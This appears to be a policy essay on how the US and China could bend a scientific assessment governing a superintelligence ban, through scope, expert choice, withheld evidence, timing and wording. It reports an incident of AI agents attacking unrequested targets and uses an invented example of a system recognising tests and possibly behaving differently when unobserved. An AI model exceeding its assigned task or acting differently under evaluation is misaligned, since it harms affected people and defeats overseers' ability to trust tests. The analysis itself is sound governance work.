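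In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also opposes a ban, calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He welcomes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, because it advocates steps similar to his own. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The audits could produce better evidence about American systems, but the commitments do not oblige the companies to show it to China.

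In general terms, Chinese statements favour control of AI more than American ones do. Xi said during his visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Bessent has since come close to Xi's position, saying he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, and Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

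The current American administration would probably be reluctant to keep a ban if it thought the country was losing its lead as a result, but its statements don't show that it would misrepresent evidence to avoid one. We know even less about what China would do, because a government that wants AI under human control could support either finding, depending on whether it thinks developers have achieved that control.

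### Choosing the question

Governments could influence the finding by limiting the assessment's scope in advance, as they did when they confined the UN panel to non-military uses of AI. A government that wanted a finding of "safe" could propose assessing only systems that companies intend to release. This would exclude models that companies use internally to build better models, and that use is the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down.

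A government hoping for a finding of "not safe" would want the question to be as broad as possible. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, lists reasons people worry about AI, including its electricity use, lost jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and the concentration of political power. If a system had to raise none of these concerns to count as "safe", no system would ever pass, even one that people could control perfectly. Each concern is legitimate, so a delegate who raised one would be hard to accuse of obstruction.

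The word "superintelligence" could also cause trouble, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese text doesn't contain it.

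If "superintelligence" is used in the American sense, a finding about it could apply to an ordinary chatbot. One delegate could argue that hundreds of millions of people already use superintelligence without a catastrophe. Another could cite a chatbot's bad medical advice as proof that superintelligence is dangerous. A careful definition in the mandate would prevent both arguments, but it would have to mean the same thing in every official language. In 1958, the Russian and English specifications for seismographs differed in meaning, and nobody dealt with the difference until the two sides were already arguing about the results.

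### Choosing the experts

In 2008, American diplomats canvassed other governments to get their preferred candidate elected as an IPCC co-chair. A government could influence an AI assessment more by choosing who leads it, because well-qualified people disagree about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

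Amodei and Lifland have both thought about the problem for years. A panel of experts who agreed with Amodei would probably accept weaker evidence of safety than a panel who agreed with Lifland. A government could fill its list with either kind of expert without nominating anyone unqualified, and outsiders would find this much harder to criticise than the appointment of an obvious loyalist.

Rules on conflicts of interest would not solve the problem, because many of the people who know frontier systems best work for the companies that build them. Excluding them might leave the panel unable to understand the best evidence that a control method works, which would favour a finding of "not safe". Including them would give seats to people whose employers could earn a great deal from a finding of "safe". Not all employees side with their employers' commercial interests, but few governments would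 want to rely on that.

### Who sees the tests?

China kept laboratory records from the scientists studying the origins of COVID-19, and a state could do the same with tests of its AI systems. A company has already withheld important evidence from the public for a reason that would persuade rival states even more. In autumn 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

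METR's staff had seen extensive private data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check most of the reasoning.

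METR was measuring the pace of research, but an assessment of superintelligence safety would run into the same difficulty, since good evidence that developers can control a system will often reveal how the system works. The United States would have an obvious reason to withhold such evidence from Chinese experts, as would China from American ones. Export rules could add a legal reason. AsiaOne reported that China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites. If the controls took effect, officials might cite them to refuse foreign evaluators a copy of a model, even though the commerce ministry has said that one aim is to prevent misuse.

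A state that wanted the assessment to find superintelligence safe would publish its successful tests and keep the failures secret. If it wanted a finding of "not safe", it could do the opposite, or refuse to accept a rival's results without seeing the data. Such a refusal would often be reasonable, so it would also be a good way to disguise obstruction.

The ban would put some pressure on states to disclose evidence. If it stayed in force until assessors found that a system was safe, missing evidence would count against lifting it. A state that wanted to build the system would need to show its rivals enough evidence to convince them it was safe. But a leading state that preferred to keep its rivals from building could withhold its evidence.

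Even full access might not settle the question. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who had seen the same files and agreed about the danger could still disagree about the threshold, which would decide whether the ban ended under a lifting condition.

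### When to decide

Governments have spent nearly three years arguing over when the IPCC should publish its next reports. AI assessments could become outdated much sooner. METR published its review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered.

Under a ban, researchers would presumably keep revising their designs on paper and testing the methods on weaker systems. A government that wanted a finding of "not safe" could ask for new tests after every revision. Retesting would often be good scientific practice, because a small change can alter how a system behaves, but it might keep the assessment from ever finishing. A government that wanted a finding of "safe" would press for a decision soon after a good result, before evaluators had tried harder tests. It could also claim that a rival was about to break the ban, which would make waiting seem more dangerous than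 rushing.

In a close race, even short delays could be valuable. Amodei's plan includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland's median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, are that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If these estimates are roughly right, a government could gain as much from one extra round of review as from a rule that the other side would have fought openly.

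### One sentence, bent both ways

A statement can mislead without being false, like some of the IPCC sentences to which Saudi Arabia had the word "unabated" added. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, gives an example from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

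Governments would have similar opportunities. The following example is invented. Suppose that evaluators have tested a method for controlling advanced AI and that the authors of an assessment bring this sentence to an approval session:

"The method failed in 3 of 1,000 trials, but the system recognised about 400 of the trials as tests (medium confidence)."

Two governments ask for changes, each giving reasons that the IPCC's rules would allow:

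| | Government that wants "safe" | Government that wants "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Give the result as a percentage, which ministers will find easier to read | Call the failures "losses of control", as the chapter does |
| Second request | Move the recognised tests to a footnote, because a later paragraph covers them | Add that a system may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it |
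| Third request | Delete the confidence rating, because the trials are a matter of record | Delete the numbers, because they come from a single laboratory |
| Sentence if it gets everything | "The method kept the system under control in 99.7% of trials." | "The method has allowed losses of control, and tests cannot guarantee that it would work in use." |

Both final sentences are consistent with the evidence, so authors who checked only for accuracy could accept either, but neither gives a minister enough information to judge the danger. If the system did a million tasks a day and failed at the measured rate of 0.3%, it would fail 3,000 times. If all three failures came from the 600 trials it did not recognise as tests, the better estimate would be 0.5%, or 5,000 failures a day. Whether either number is tolerable depends on what a failure involves, which both governments have left out.

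If the session needed consensus, neither government would get everything it wanted. They might settle on "The method was largely effective under test conditions". Both could accept this, since one would later quote "largely effective" and the other "under test conditions". The approved text would be vaguer than the draft, and the governments would resume their argument about lifting the ban by disputing what the text meant.

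Governments could avoid some of this by agreeing on a numerical standard before testing began. For example, they might require fewer than one failure per million tasks that the system did not recognise as tests. To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The wording of the summary would then matter much less, but governments would bargain over the standard instead, as the scientists in Geneva did when they raised the threshold for their detection network to five kilotons.

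### Refusing to endorse the result

A government that failed to get the text it wanted could refuse to endorse it, as the United States did with UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* in 2025. If lifting the ban required every government's agreement, a single government could keep the ban in place by refusing to endorse a finding of "safe". Refusing to endorse a finding of "not safe" could not lift the ban, but a government that wanted to build superintelligence could cite its own refusal as evidence that there was no scientific consensus on the danger, and use this to justify leaving the treaty.

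States sometimes refuse to support a scientific assessment for reasons unrelated to its text. The United States voted against appointing the UN's AI panel before the panel had written anything, so the experts could not have won American support by changing their wording.

The IPCC can finish a report without American approval, and the evidence about the climate will be just as good. But a ban on superintelligence would be in serious danger of failing if the United States or China rejected the finding, because together they have about 90% of the relevant computing power. The other governments would know this, so they might accept weaker wording to keep both countries involved, even if the voting rules let them outvote either one.

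### Would a shared danger keep states honest?

The leading state would also suffer if people lost control of a superintelligence, so it has a strong reason to want accurate evidence before building one. Governments therefore have more in common here than on climate change, where an oil exporter can gain from delay even if everyone accepts the science. In both versions of the invented example above, neither state wants the ban lifted when the probability of safety is 0.90. Their rivalry affects what they want only at higher probabilities.

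Recent events partly support this reply. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Such damage would cross borders, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

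But the reply depends on both governments believing in the danger. If the leader put the loss from the worst outcome at 10 units rather than 100, it would want the ban lifted once the probability of safety passed 0.625. Disagreement about the evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose the leader puts the probability of safety at 0.97 and the trailing state says 0.80. In the version of the example where the ban favours neither side, that state would oppose lifting the ban whatever it believed, so the leader can't tell whether 0.80 is the trailing state's sincere estimate.

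Fear of cheating weakens the reply further. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will secretly build superintelligence during the ban. The ban then protects it less, so it would want the ban lifted once superintelligence was 89% likely to be safe, instead of 94%. If it put the chance of cheating at 60%, 77% would be enough. Two governments that both feared losing control could therefore still race, because each expected the other to build superintelligence anyway. Lifland favours an immediate pause and an international deal, but if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Good verification would reduce the fear of cheating more than further evidence of danger could.

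A state may also want to know the truth without wanting to share it. If it found a serious flaw in its own control methods, it would want to fix it. Warning its rival might prevent a disaster that would harm both, but it would also reveal how the state's systems worked and admit a failure. The new incident channel will show how governments handle this choice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that public statements do not yet explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

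The shared danger would probably stop either government from approving a system it expects to escape control, but it is much less likely to stop them from hiding evidence or giving too much weight to tests that favour what they already want.

### Could scientists settle the matter without governments?

Scientists do not need permission to publish, and those who had studied the evidence would publicly criticize governments that distorted a finding. The International AI Safety Report came out in 2026 without American backing. METR was able to tell the public that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, which an outsider could not have known.

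This works well in climate science because researchers in many countries can take their own measurements. In AI, independent scientists can test models that companies have published or opened to users, but they often cannot see the most capable internal ones or repeat an expensive training run. They would also have no superintelligence to test while the ban lasted, so they would have to extrapolate any finding from weaker systems. Experts who saw the same evidence could still disagree about how far those results would apply to superintelligence.

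Independent publication would protect better against a false finding of "safe" than against a false finding of "not safe". One well-documented failure can refute a claim that a control method is reliable, and a single evaluator or employee might be able to reveal it. To overturn a false "not safe" finding, scientists would need to show that a method worked across a very wide range of tests, which would require the cooperation of the company or state that held the systems. Fortunately, scientists are better placed to expose a false "safe" finding, whose consequences could be irreversible, but they would still need an insider who knew about the failure and was free to report it.
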